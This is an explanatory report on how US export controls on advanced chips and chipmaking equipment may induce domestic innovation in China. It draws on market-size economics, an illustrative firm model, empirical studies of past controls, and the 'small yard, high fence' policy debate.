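# Designing Chip Export Controls to Limit Induced Domestic Innovation in the Targeted Country

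## What is induced domestic innovation, and what can the designer of a control change?

An export control is a government rule that forbids firms to sell certain goods to certain foreign buyers, or requires them to get a licence first. Since 2018 the United States has used such rules to slow China's progress in advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Each rule keeps Chinese buyers from getting something they want. It also removes the foreign competitors of any Chinese firm able to make a substitute, which gives that firm customers it could not have won before. Induced domestic innovation, also called induced indigenous innovation, is the extra research and development that firms in the targeted country do because of a control or because they fear one.

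The word "anyway" makes that definition hard to apply, because China was trying to build a chip industry before the controls began. In 2014 Beijing set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that cutting reliance on foreign chipmaking machines was also official policy before the American controls of April 2018. Some of the research that followed the controls would therefore have happened under open trade. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls accelerated a long-standing drive. Under the definition, only that acceleration counts as induced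 innovation.

Import substitution means replacing imported goods with goods made at home, which doesn't require innovation. For example, a Chinese factory might switch from an American machine to an existing Chinese one. But the Chinese machine-maker may spend the money from that sale on developing a better model.

An American official drafting a control chooses how many products it covers, which part of the supply chain it targets, when it starts, how far in advance firms can anticipate it, and whether older products stay on sale. Each choice changes how much a Chinese firm stands to gain from research, though the official has no say over whether China wants its own chip industry.

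### Four layers of supply

The supply chain for advanced chips has more than 1,000 steps across many countries, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021). Most of the argument about export controls concerns four layers: chips, the factories that make them, the machines in those factories, and the parts in those machines.

American firms lead in AI chips, which are processors built to train or run AI models. Nvidia and AMD design these chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. In November 2025 the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025), a statement to Congress by a former White House and State Department official who favours tighter controls.

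A fab is a factory that makes chips. Taiwan's TSMC runs fabs that manufacture other companies' designs, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, makes chips that Huawei has designed. Huawei also reportedly used shell companies to deceive TSMC into making two million Ascend processors for it (CSIS, *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*).

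Fabs use deposition tools to lay thin films of material on a disc of silicon, lithography tools to print the circuit pattern with light, and etching tools to carve the pattern out. A new fab costs $10–20 billion, and chipmaking equipment accounts for 70–80% of that, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). McGuire attributes 80–85% of the world market for this equipment to five firms: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and cost up to nearly $400 million each. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines still pattern most layers of every modern chip.

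Chinese toolmakers have a significant share of the world market for some of these tools and almost none for others. In 2025 they held 10.2% of the market for etching and cleaning tools, 9.8% for deposition tools and 0.2% for lithography tools (Dohmen and Feldgoise 2026, *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*). Chinese plans call for five DUV lithography machines a year, compared with 130 from ASML (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). Chinese toolmakers have a larger share of their home market, where they supplied about 35% of the machines installed in fabs in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier (Wang 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). They received only about 23% of Chinese firms' spending on new equipment, according to data from a Chinese research firm published by South Korea's Electronic Times (2026), probably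 because the machines China still imports are more expensive.

Chipmaking machines are built from parts such as vacuum pumps, radio-frequency generators, gas-delivery units, mirrors and lenses. One EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts. According to The Machine Behind AI, an online guide to the industry, ASML buys its optics from Carl Zeiss SMT and its lasers from Trumpf, German firms that are each its sole supplier. McGuire adds that the advanced tools of ASML and Tokyo Electron need parts that only American firms make. This gives the US government influence over machines built in Europe and Japan.

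So Huawei needs SMIC, SMIC needs foreign lithography machines, and a Chinese firm trying to build such a machine needs foreign parts. A link in this chain is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers that their refusal to sell would stop the buyer for years. Khan's list of chokepoints also includes some outside the four layers, such as chip-design software and the light-sensitive chemicals that lithography requires.

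A control on one layer of the chip supply chain creates customers for domestic firms in that layer and hinders the firms that buy from it. If the United States bans exports of AI chips to China, Chinese data centres turn to Huawei. If it bans exports of etching machines, Chinese fabs turn to Chinese toolmakers, and the fabs that would have made Huawei's chips have fewer or worse machines.

### The market-size effect

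Economists have long had reason to expect firms to invest more in research when they anticipate a larger market, a tendency called the market-size effect. In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), Jacob Schmookler argued that people invent for gain, as they do other business, and he titled two chapters "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market."

Schmookler found a correlation between sales and invention, but the causation could run from invention to sales, since a good invention creates a large market for itself. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boom. Over 30 years, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, for reasons unrelated to the state of pharmaceutical science. Acemoglu and Linn used population and income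 figures to calculate how large the market for each category of drug would have become if people of a given age had kept the same habits. They then compared this potential market with the drugs that regulators approved.

A 1% larger potential market led to 6% more new drugs, many of them generics (copies of drugs whose patents had expired). The increase was about 4% without generics, and 4–6% for drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States. Acemoglu and Linn explain these seemingly oversized effects by pointing out that actual sales grew by roughly 4% when the potential market grew by 1%, so innovation rose about in proportion to what customers spent.

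Later work found a much weaker response. In *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) estimated an elasticity of 0.23, so a 10% larger market brings about 2.3% more new drugs. They estimated that each additional new chemical entity requires about $2.5 billion in extra revenue. Most earlier studies had put the elasticity near 0.5. It is well established that larger markets lead to more new drugs, but the size of the effect is uncertain even for drugs, where approvals are easy to count. None of these estimates can be applied to chips without adjustment.

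In Acemoglu and Linn's model, which underlies the drug estimates, firms do no research on a product unless the yearly profit from owning the best version, multiplied by the rate of innovation that a dollar of research buys, exceeds the interest rate. For a product below that threshold, a larger market leads firms to start research only if it raises the profit enough to cross the threshold.

### One firm's decision

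A simple model shows what this threshold means for an export control. Suppose a Chinese firm is deciding whether to develop an AI chip. It invests if

p × m × (sales it can win) > F

where p is the chance that the research succeeds, m is the profit margin on each dollar of sales before research costs, and F is the cost of the research. The sales it can win are its share s of a market worth M, but never more than K, the value of what its fabs can produce. All the sums are yearly, with F spread over the years in which the chip would sell.

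The numbers that follow are invented. Let p be 0.5, m be 0.3, M be $10 billion and F be $0.4 billion. Under open trade, most customers prefer Nvidia, and the Chinese firm can hope for 5% of the market. A full ban on foreign chips raises its share to 60%, and the other 40% goes to smuggled chips, stockpiles and other Chinese suppliers. In the third case, a second control, such as one on chipmaking equipment, limits the firm's output to $1 billion.

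| Case | Sales the firm can win | Expected profit before research cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trade (s = 5%) | $0.5 billion | $0.075 billion | Stays out |
| Full ban (s = 60%) | $6 billion | $0.9 billion | Invests |
| Full ban, output held to K = $1 billion | $1 billion | $0.15 billion | Stays out |

The firm breaks even at sales of about $2.67 billion, which is F divided by p × m. A ban on chips alone raises its sales far above that level, so the American government in effect funds a rival's research by giving it Nvidia's customers. In the third row, those customers still want $6 billion worth of chips from the firm, but the fabs can make only a sixth of that, so the firm does not earn back its research costs.

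A whole industry would respond less abruptly than this single firm, since companies differ in skill and cost and break even at different times. The drug studies give a rough range for the response. The ban in the example multiplies the firm's possible sales by twelve. If research rose in proportion to sales, as Acemoglu and Linn's results imply, it would also rise twelvefold. With an elasticity of 0.23, it would rise by a factor of about 1.8. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the evidence, since no drug market ever grew twelvefold because of a government order, but they show how much the predicted response depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured precisely.

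### Where each design choice enters

The breadth of a control determines how large a market it opens to domestic firms. A rule that stops foreign firms from selling any kind of AI chip to the targeted country opens a larger market than one that covers only the few most powerful models.

A chokepoint lowers p, because a project is more likely to fail without the right machines or design software. It can also lower K, because a working design may still be impossible to produce in quantity. Under the full ban in the example, p would have to fall from 50% to about 22% before the firm gave up. Real limits on output look severe, since IAPS expects China to make only 1–2% as many AI chips in 2026 as American companies do, and attributes this to the controls on equipment.

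The timing of a control matters because F depends on how much of the development work a firm has already done. A firm that starts from nothing must hire engineers, find suppliers and pay for years of failed prototypes. ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years bringing EUV lithography to market. Once a firm has done part of such work, it can't recover the money it has spent, so only the remaining cost counts as F. A ban can therefore lead a firm that is halfway through to finish, even if the same ban would not lead a beginner to start.

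Predictability changes the expected value of s. Firms commit money to research before they know whether a ban will come or how long it will last, so they must weigh a 60% share in one future against a 5% share in another. Acemoglu and Linn's results suggest that drug companies make similar forecasts, with their research responding to changes in demand they expect 10 to 20 years ahead. Fear of a control could similarly start research in China before Washington had written any rule.

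Continued sales of older products keep s down. If Nvidia may sell China a chip from an earlier generation, some customers will buy it instead of a Huawei chip. Washington has licensed such sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200. Foreign availability also keeps s down, because the buyer can get an equivalent product from a foreign seller the control does not bind, but the control then denies the buyer very little.

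Halving any one of p, m, s and M has the same effect, because they are multiplied together, as long as the fabs can meet demand. This no longer holds when K is the limit. In the third row of the table, Washington could let in enough older chips to cut the firm's share from 60% to 30%, and expected profit would stay at $0.15 billion because the firm could not have filled the lost orders. The older chips would reduce expected profit only if they cut the firm's share below 10%. Selling older chips to discourage research therefore works best against a competitor with plenty of fab capacity.

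### What the model omits

State subsidies are the largest omission. In the third row, the firm falls $0.25 billion a year short of covering its research, and a government that wants the chip can pay the difference. Khan put China's subsidies to its chip industry at $15 billion a year, enough to fill sixty such gaps. Subsidies can fund research more easily than they can raise output, since a subsidised firm with too few lithography machines still cannot make more than K. But they can also go to machine-makers, which may raise K over some years.

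Subsidies also change when a control arrives. According to Khan, fabs received 65% of the money in an early round of Chinese support, while equipment and materials together received only 8%. CSIS reports that Beijing had put most of its resources into manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would remain available, and that it has since committed large sums to research to counter American policy. Research that a firm does with that new money is also induced, even though no customer paid for it.

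Firms and governments also develop products for reasons other than the profit on them. When the United States cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, the company stood to lose its phone and network equipment businesses along with its access to chips. Developing a chip at a loss made sense if the alternative was to abandon those businesses. The Chinese government wants a chip supply that no foreign government can interrupt, and may keep paying for one long after an investor would have stopped.

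Even where profit is the motive, the margin m does not stay at 0.3, because high profits attract competitors. If two identical firms split the 60% share in the example, each would expect $0.45 billion and cover its costs. If three firms split it, each would expect $0.3 billion and lose money. Something similar seems to have happened among China's machine-makers. Industry insiders say in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* that foreign restrictions sped up the industry's growth and drew in too many entrants, with dozens of firms now offering much the same tools. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) found that nine of ten listed Chinese equipment makers raised their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but that gross margins mostly did not rise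 with it. The entry of so many firms suggests that subsidies, or hopes of being among the survivors, matter as much as this year's profit.

The model also leaves out foreign sellers such as Nvidia and Applied Materials, which fund their research partly from Chinese sales. A control that takes away those sales may slow their research while speeding up that of their Chinese rivals.

### Timeline

The first date comes from *The Complete Timeline of US-China Technology Decoupling*, the H200 dates come from ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and most of the others come from McGuire and the Congressional Research Service.

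- April 2018: Washington bars the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from buying American components.
- 2019: Washington cuts off Huawei. The Netherlands withholds EUV machines from China.
- 2020: The Huawei controls extend to chips made abroad with American technology. SMIC joins the Entity List of firms to which exports need a licence.
- October 2022: Country-wide controls begin on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.
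- October 2023: New limits catch chips that Nvidia had modified for China.
- December 2024: Controls reach high-bandwidth memory and more equipment.
- 2025: Washington restricts Nvidia's H20, then licenses it. In December it agrees to H200 sales.
- January 2026: Case-by-case licensing of the H200 begins.
- November 2026: A rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) requires licences for AI chips bound for data centres that provide large-scale computing to Chinese-headquartered firms.

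## How much domestic innovation do controls cause?

People who say that export controls speed up Chinese innovation may mean that demand for domestic suppliers rises, that Chinese firms do more research, or that Chinese products get better. One can happen without the others, since chipmakers may want Chinese machines that nobody can build, and a toolmaker can double its research and still fail to improve its products. There is strong evidence that controls increase demand for domestic suppliers. Estimates of their effect on research range from no detectable change to an increase of about half in the affected firms' research spending, and there is no reliable estimate of how much they improve Chinese products.

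### The wish for Chinese suppliers

China has sought self-sufficiency in semiconductors since at least 2006, when a national science plan called for it, according to Gregory Allen's CSIS study of equipment makers. A September 2015 roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half of the chipmaking machines for 90–32 nanometre processes by 2020, and 30% of those for the newer 20–14 nanometre processes by 2025. It also called for them to make an advanced DUV lithography machine by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state money in 2021, a year before Washington imposed country-wide controls on chipmaking equipment.

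Chinese customers were slower to favor domestic chips. The government had pressed them for decades to buy Chinese, with disappointing results, because foreign chips generally worked better, according to Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell of CSIS. The American ban on sales to ZTE in April 2018 gave customers their own reason to switch. A month later Pony Ma, chairman of the internet company Tencent, said the affair had shown that advanced mobile payments were not enough without devices, microchips and operating systems. The memory maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers in 2019, before any significant American control applied to it.

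The controls therefore seem to have changed customers' minds more than the government's, and the market-size effect depends on customers' orders. Allen argues that partial controls cause nearly as much substitution as strict ones, and believes that no American concession could now persuade China to stop replacing foreign machines.

### The 2007 rule

The most detailed estimate of the effect on research comes from the China Military Catch-All Rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in June 2007, a decade before the chip dispute. The rule required American exporters to get a licence for certain goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use in China.

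*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes use of how officials drafted the rule. The July 2006 draft covered 77 categories of goods. After public comments, officials reviewed each category's military uses, how much of it the United States exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 categories and controlled the other 59.

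This gave Liu and colleagues two groups of Chinese firms to compare, about 10,400 in all. The affected firms had imported at least one of the 59 controlled goods before 2007. The comparison firms had imported some of the 18 dropped goods and none of the controlled ones. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the comparison firms' change after 2007 from the affected firms' change, which removes any growth in research the two groups shared. It assumes that without the rule the groups' research and patenting would have moved in parallel, as they had before 2007. The data run to 2013.

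| Outcome | Share of firms before 2007 | Change in that share (percentage points) | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the US | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |
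| Other patent applications | 12% | +2.9 | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on applications | 14% | +2.3 | +30.4% |

The rule did not formally restrict civilian trade, but many American exporters, especially smaller ones, couldn't work out their customers' ties to the Chinese military and stopped selling to anyone who might get them into trouble. The affected customers did not make up the loss by buying more from other countries. They did more research, and their patents rose in other fields as well as in substitutes for the goods they had lost. Firms that had never done research responded about as much as firms that had.

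All these firms bought the controlled goods, but the market-size effect concerns sellers. Liu and colleagues also compared 1,321 domestic suppliers of controlled goods with 677 suppliers of the dropped ones. Patent applications related to controlled goods rose by 361% among the first group, but from only about 0.02 per firm each year. The increase was about 0.07 per firm, or roughly 90 extra applications a year across all 1,321 suppliers. Their research spending did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that firms do more research when they lose an input than it does for the market-size effect.

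### How firm the 2007 figures are

Part of the fall in imports comes from how the comparison firms were chosen. By definition, they had bought none of the controlled goods before 2007, so their purchases could only stay at zero or rise. An affected firm that had bought one American lathe and didn't need another would be counted as a fall in imports. When Liu and colleagues compared goods instead of firms, imports of controlled goods still dropped, but the estimates were imprecise because there were only 77 categories.

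The 49.1% rise in research spending also needs careful interpretation. Two-thirds of the firms had reported no research before the rule, and some of them started afterward. If these new starters spent about as much as firms already doing research, they account for roughly two-thirds of the estimated increase. That fits the threshold in Acemoglu and Linn's model. But a percentage increase from zero is undefined, so Liu and colleagues used a formula that behaves like a logarithm but accepts zeros. Because so many firms reported zero, the resulting percentage depends partly on the unit used to measure spending.

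To check whether the two groups were too different to compare, Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a comparison firm of similar size, growth and research record. In this matched sample, patenting still rose clearly, but the rise in research spending shrank to about 10% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. One reason may be that 83% of observations in the matched sample already showed research spending before 2007, so fewer firms could start spending. A second check weighted the comparison firms so that their earlier path resembled that of the affected firms, and kept only firms with complete records. In this check, research spending rose significantly but total patents did not. Patents related to the controlled goods rose in both checks, so that result is the most robust.

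Patents are a poor measure of capability because many protect minor improvements. *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026) presents the research as a warning that controls can spur the breakthroughs they aim to prevent, but the study counted patents. Liu and colleagues found a similar rise in patents that the Chinese patent office later granted, which suggests that the firms were not simply copying foreign inventions. The affected firms' sales nevertheless fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison firms. By 2013, the extra research had not made up for the lost imports.

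The supplier result may also exaggerate the effect of the rule. The Chinese tax records that show which firms sell to which begin only in 2014, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that the suppliers of 2014 had also been suppliers in earlier years. Some of these firms may have won their customers because they had already invented a good substitute. In that case, the method selects firms that had already innovated successfully.

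### From machine tools to chips

The 59 controlled categories included machine tools, jet engines, computers, lasers, telephone switches and navigation instruments. One category covered instruments for testing semiconductor wafers, and none covered chips. A firm that can no longer buy an American lathe can often find another way to cut the metal, but a fab that can't buy an EUV machine from ASML has no other supplier. Six years of data after a control would also be too short to show the outcome of an effort to develop such a machine, which took ASML 17 years.

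This difference may make the 2007 estimate too low in some respects and too high in others. The chip controls are much stricter, and Beijing has spent far more in response, so they may well have induced more research than the 2007 rule did. But the technology is also harder to develop, so a given amount of research probably produces less capability.

Chinese firms also had more foreign alternatives to American suppliers than after the 2007 rule, when they found few. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) tracked monthly trade in chips and chipmaking equipment from January 2017 to August 2024, through four rounds of American controls. The controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2%, or about $11.45 billion a year, with the largest increase coming from the European Union.

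Much of the money the chip controls diverted from American toolmakers went to European and Japanese ones, at least for a while, so Chinese toolmakers gained less than they would have if every supplier had enforced a ban. Stockpiling probably added to the surge in European and Japanese sales. Allen notes that Chinese fabs bought foreign machines early because they expected tighter rules, and that many of those machines were probably still uninstalled in 2024.

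### Firms on the Entity List

Several economists have studied more recent controls by following Chinese firms that the US government put on its Entity List. Their results differ even on whether patenting rises or falls.

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared firms added to the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with similar unlisted firms. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when patents were weighted by citations. The whole decline came from firms that had worked with American inventors. Firms without such partners filed somewhat more patents than before. The 2007 rule mainly restricted access to goods, whereas listing can also cut a firm off from American collaborators, which may explain why patenting rose after the 2007 rule but fell after listing.

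The effects also spread along the supply chain. Chinese patenting rose modestly in fields that supplied technology to the listed firms' fields, and fell in fields that relied on technology from the listed firms' fields. Both results fit the idea that a control helps domestic suppliers at their customers' expense.

*Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025) found a different result for 2,891 manufacturers on the Chinese stock market between 2015 and 2023. Firms on the Entity List, together with their publicly traded parents and subsidiaries, increased their patent applications by about 28%. The share of their applications granted within 18 months fell by nearly four percentage points, compared with an average of about 9% across all firms. Fast approval is only a rough sign of quality, because the patent office also speeds up patents in fields that the government favours. Still, the two results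 suggest that some firms responded to being put on the Entity List by filing more patents, but less valuable ones.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found no significant change in listed firms' research spending between 2015 and 2022. Earlier studies reported that listed firms became more research-intensive, but they measured research intensity as research spending divided by total assets, and Hayakawa and Yang found that the assets had shrunk. The firms facing the strictest licensing also received more government subsidies, which may have kept their research going.

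*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimated that listing cut a firm's revenue by 58%, its workforce by 33% and its assets by 36%, without making it noticeably more likely to fail. A firm that loses half its revenue but maintains its research budget is devoting a larger share of its revenue to research. For U.S. policymakers, however, total research spending matters more than that share, and the total did not grow, according to Hayakawa and Yang's figures.

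Huawei is the best-known exception, but even there the controls are not the obvious cause. Its research spending rose 70% in the three years before the US government listed it, from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018. It rose another 59% over the next four years, to 161.5 billion yuan in 2022.

### Toolmakers, solar cells and electric cars

Research spending by China's toolmakers also grew fast before the controls. Allen collected figures for the eight largest publicly traded ones. Their spending was low before 2015, then grew very quickly both before and after the United States restricted sales to Chinese fabs. After 2021 it kept rising, but at a somewhat slower rate.

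Allen offers two explanations for the slowdown. The first is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 may have made Chinese customers more eager for local machines while still letting Chinese toolmakers buy American parts and hire American experts. The rules of 2022 and 2023 took that help away, when customers and officials were already very eager for local machines. The second is that fabs may have had less money for Chinese machines because they were stockpiling foreign ones. Allen does not claim that the figures settle the matter, and they leave out Shanghai Microelectronics Equipment, China's main lithography firm, and the toolmakers that Huawei has set up, whose research budgets are secret and may be large.

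These figures rule out the claim that the controls created China's equipment industry, but they are much weaker evidence that the controls added nothing. Growth rates tend to fall as firms get bigger, so growth might have slowed more without the controls. The years before 2022 are also an imperfect baseline, because Chinese firms had feared being cut off since at least 2018. In an industry growing this fast, a control could raise research spending by a fifth without noticeably changing the trend.

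Allen also compares chips with solar cells and electric cars, where China progressed fastest. The United States did not restrict exports of the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the machines. Naura, which makes equipment for both solar cells and chips, has succeeded in solar but trailed in chips. Allen attributes the difference mainly to the difficulty of chipmaking equipment. Foreign companies helped China's electric car industry. Tesla buys more than 95% of the parts for its Shanghai factory locally, according to a Chinese state newspaper that Allen cites. The suppliers Tesla developed now sell to its Chinese rivals.

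The comparison shows that open trade does not reliably keep a Chinese industry weak. Tesla's orders gave Chinese parts makers a larger market, as a ban on foreign parts would have, and its engineers taught them how to meet its standards. But the comparison can't show how controls affect an industry as difficult as chipmaking equipment. That would require knowing how Naura's chip business would have done without the controls.

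### From research to better products

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell at CSIS believe the controls have won Chinese toolmakers a home market that decades of industrial policy could not. Before the controls tightened, these firms supplied only about 10–15% of China's chipmaking equipment, despite years of subsidy. Their share then rose to 35% in 2025, which by their count beat the government's 30% target, and reached 40% for etching and thin-film deposition. On this reading, the toolmakers already had state money, and the controls brought them the customers they lacked.

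Comparing the result with the 30% target makes it look better than it is. The 2015 roadmap set that target for machines used in 20–14 nanometre processes, but Shivakumar and colleagues think the recent gains mostly come from machines for older processes. The roadmap's target for 90–32 nanometre machines was 50% by 2020. Chinese-made chips fell further short of their target, meeting about 30% of domestic demand in 2025 against a goal of 70%.

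Market share is also a better measure of import substitution than of capability. The government has told Chinese firms to buy domestic machines even where foreign ones are better, and has reportedly ordered telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Such orders can raise a Chinese supplier's share without improving its product, though the product may improve later as the supplier learns from its customers.

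Some controls have reduced China's capability, at least for a time. Allen reports that the controls reversed Chinese progress in flash memory and smartphone chip design. Shivakumar and colleagues, who think the controls spur innovation, agree that equipment restrictions have so far kept China from producing chips beyond the 7-nanometre process. They also cite reports that scientists in Shenzhen have built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. The machine would be a striking advance if it worked well enough to make chips, but the 2015 roadmap had already called for one by 2030, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed.

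Patents show more broadly where Chinese inventors get their ideas. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with earlier research papers from around the world. In 2000, 1% of the matches were with Chinese papers and 32% were with American ones. The Chinese share passed the American share in 2021, and by 2025 the shares were 26% and 17%. Chinese papers also lead as a source for semiconductor patents. Among phrases less than ten years old, 46% had first appeared in Chinese papers and 12% in American ones.

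Chen and Esposito conclude that withholding American science has become a weak way to slow China. But a falling share of foreign ideas could also be a sign of isolation. In *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025) also found that Chinese patents draw much less on overseas knowledge than they used to, and that the patents have become narrower and less innovative. The shift towards Chinese science was under way long before the chip controls, so they can't have caused most of it. It also concerns ideas that anyone can read in a journal, while China's weakness in lithography lies largely in precision parts and manufacturing experience.

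## Does a narrower control leave a smaller market for domestic firms?

American officials call a narrow control a "small yard" with a "high fence". A government bans exports of the few technologies that matter most to its security (the yard), enforces those bans strictly (the fence), and lets its firms sell everything else. The main appeal is that exporters lose little business. The approach should also limit induced innovation, because firms in the targeted country gain fewer customers when fewer foreign products leave the market.

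Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, adopted "small yard, high fence" as policy on 12 October 2022, five days after the first country-wide chip controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he noted that think tanks and universities had discussed the idea for years, and he placed the chokepoints of the most important technologies inside the yard. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), he said the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" and denied that they were a blockade. Some critics wanted much broader restrictions, including Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, who argued in a collection of responses published by Brookings that the United States had to decouple from China.

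### How the yard grew

The October 2022 rules covered the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making three kinds of advanced chips. According to *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, an early 2024 article in American Affairs by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, the thresholds were 16/14 nanometres for logic chips such as processors, 128 layers for flash memory, and 18 nanometres for DRAM, a computer's working memory. Japan and the Netherlands had wanted the threshold for logic chips at 10 nanometres or below, and neither had expected the rules to cover memory. The United States chose the wider control, apparently because reports that SMIC had produced chips with some 7-nanometre layers had alarmed the Pentagon. Talks among the three countries broke down, and the United States at first acted alone.

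In October 2023, officials changed the performance limits to cover AI chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China, and extended the equipment rules to some much older ASML lithography machines. In December 2024, they extended the controls to more equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need to move data quickly.

The list of restricted companies grew too. Washington added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018 and 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. It added 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, though many of these had helped Russia get around export controls and had little to do with advanced chips.

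In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo argued in early 2026 that Washington's idea of security-critical technology had expanded to include entire supply chains, but the rules themselves were narrower. Gregory Allen of CSIS found that the three largest American chip-equipment makers' revenue grew faster in China than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. Stockpiling explains part of that growth, but the stockpiles also show how much foreign firms could still sell. By the end of 2024 the controls covered many kinds of technology, but a large trade in older machines continued outside them.

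### Sharing the cost of research

A firm that develops an AI chip pays for the design, the software and the engineers before it sells anything. It can recover that money from any customer the chip suits, but under a narrow control, foreign sellers keep most of those customers.

In the earlier invented example, the market for AI chips is worth $10 billion a year. Suppose Washington bans only the most powerful chips, which account for $3 billion of that. The Chinese firm can win 60% of the market for banned chips, or $1.8 billion, and its usual 5% of the rest, or $0.35 billion. With a 50% chance of success and a 30% margin, its expected profit is about $0.32 billion. That is less than the research cost of $0.4 billion, so the firm doesn't invest.

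| Part of the market closed to foreign chips | Sales the firm can win | Expected profit before research cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | $0.075 billion | Stays out |
| $3 billion | $2.15 billion | $0.32 billion | Stays out |
| $5 billion | $3.25 billion | $0.49 billion | Invests |
| $10 billion | $6 billion | $0.9 billion | Invests |

The firm breaks even when the ban closes about $3.9 billion of the market, so a modest extension of a narrow ban can lead it to start a research programme that it would not have started under the original ban. Expecting an extension may be enough, because the firm's expected profit covers the research if it sees more than about a 13% chance that the $3 billion ban will become a full one before its chip goes on sale.

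All of this assumes that one research project serves both parts of the market. Suppose instead that the most powerful chips, which make up 30% of the market, needed their own project costing $0.12 billion a year, or 30% of the original research cost. The closed part alone would bring in an expected profit of $0.27 billion, so the firm would go ahead. A narrow control discourages research only if the products it covers share much of their research cost with the products it doesn't.

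A narrow control also denies the buyer less. In the $3 billion case, Chinese AI developers can still spend the other $7 billion on foreign chips, and enough of those chips may let them do much of what they could have done with the banned ones.

### The case for a smaller yard

Triolo, who is also a partner at the business consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks Washington set its thresholds in the wrong place and then left some of them unchanged. Leading chipmakers were already producing at 7 and 5 nanometres in October 2022, so the industry did not regard 16/14 nanometres as advanced. Triolo suggests moving the manufacturing threshold to 3 or 2 nanometres and restricting AI chips only from Nvidia's Rubin or Feynman generation onwards. An advisory panel of industry experts would help officials review these limits regularly.

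Triolo would also lift the controls on memory altogether. Memory is easier to make than logic chips and doesn't need the most advanced lithography, so a Chinese toolmaker has a better chance of building a machine that works. On this account, barring American firms from equipping Chinese memory fabs gives Chinese toolmakers a place to test and improve their machines. They can then apply what they have learned to machines for logic chips, which spreads their research costs across both markets.

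YMTC had already started replacing its American suppliers three years before the memory controls, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on the project full time, according to CSIS. But a fab looking for alternatives can still buy an American machine if the Chinese one is not good enough. The 2022 rules removed that option for advanced memory, so they probably gave Chinese toolmakers orders they would otherwise have lost.

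*Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, published in December 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, recommends narrowing the controls in a different way. It would ban the sale of any chip to organisations that threaten American security, such as companies on the Entity List. Other Chinese companies could order any American chip after a fixed wait of perhaps 6 or 12 months from its release. A Chinese chip designer would then have most ordinary customers to itself only during that wait, after which it would have to compete with Nvidia.

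ITIF argues that semiconductor firms depend on scale because a large market spreads high initial costs over more chips. Sales to China would give American firms more money for research and deny Chinese firms the scale to compete abroad. ITIF accepts that China will eventually stop depending on American chips, and aims to delay that.

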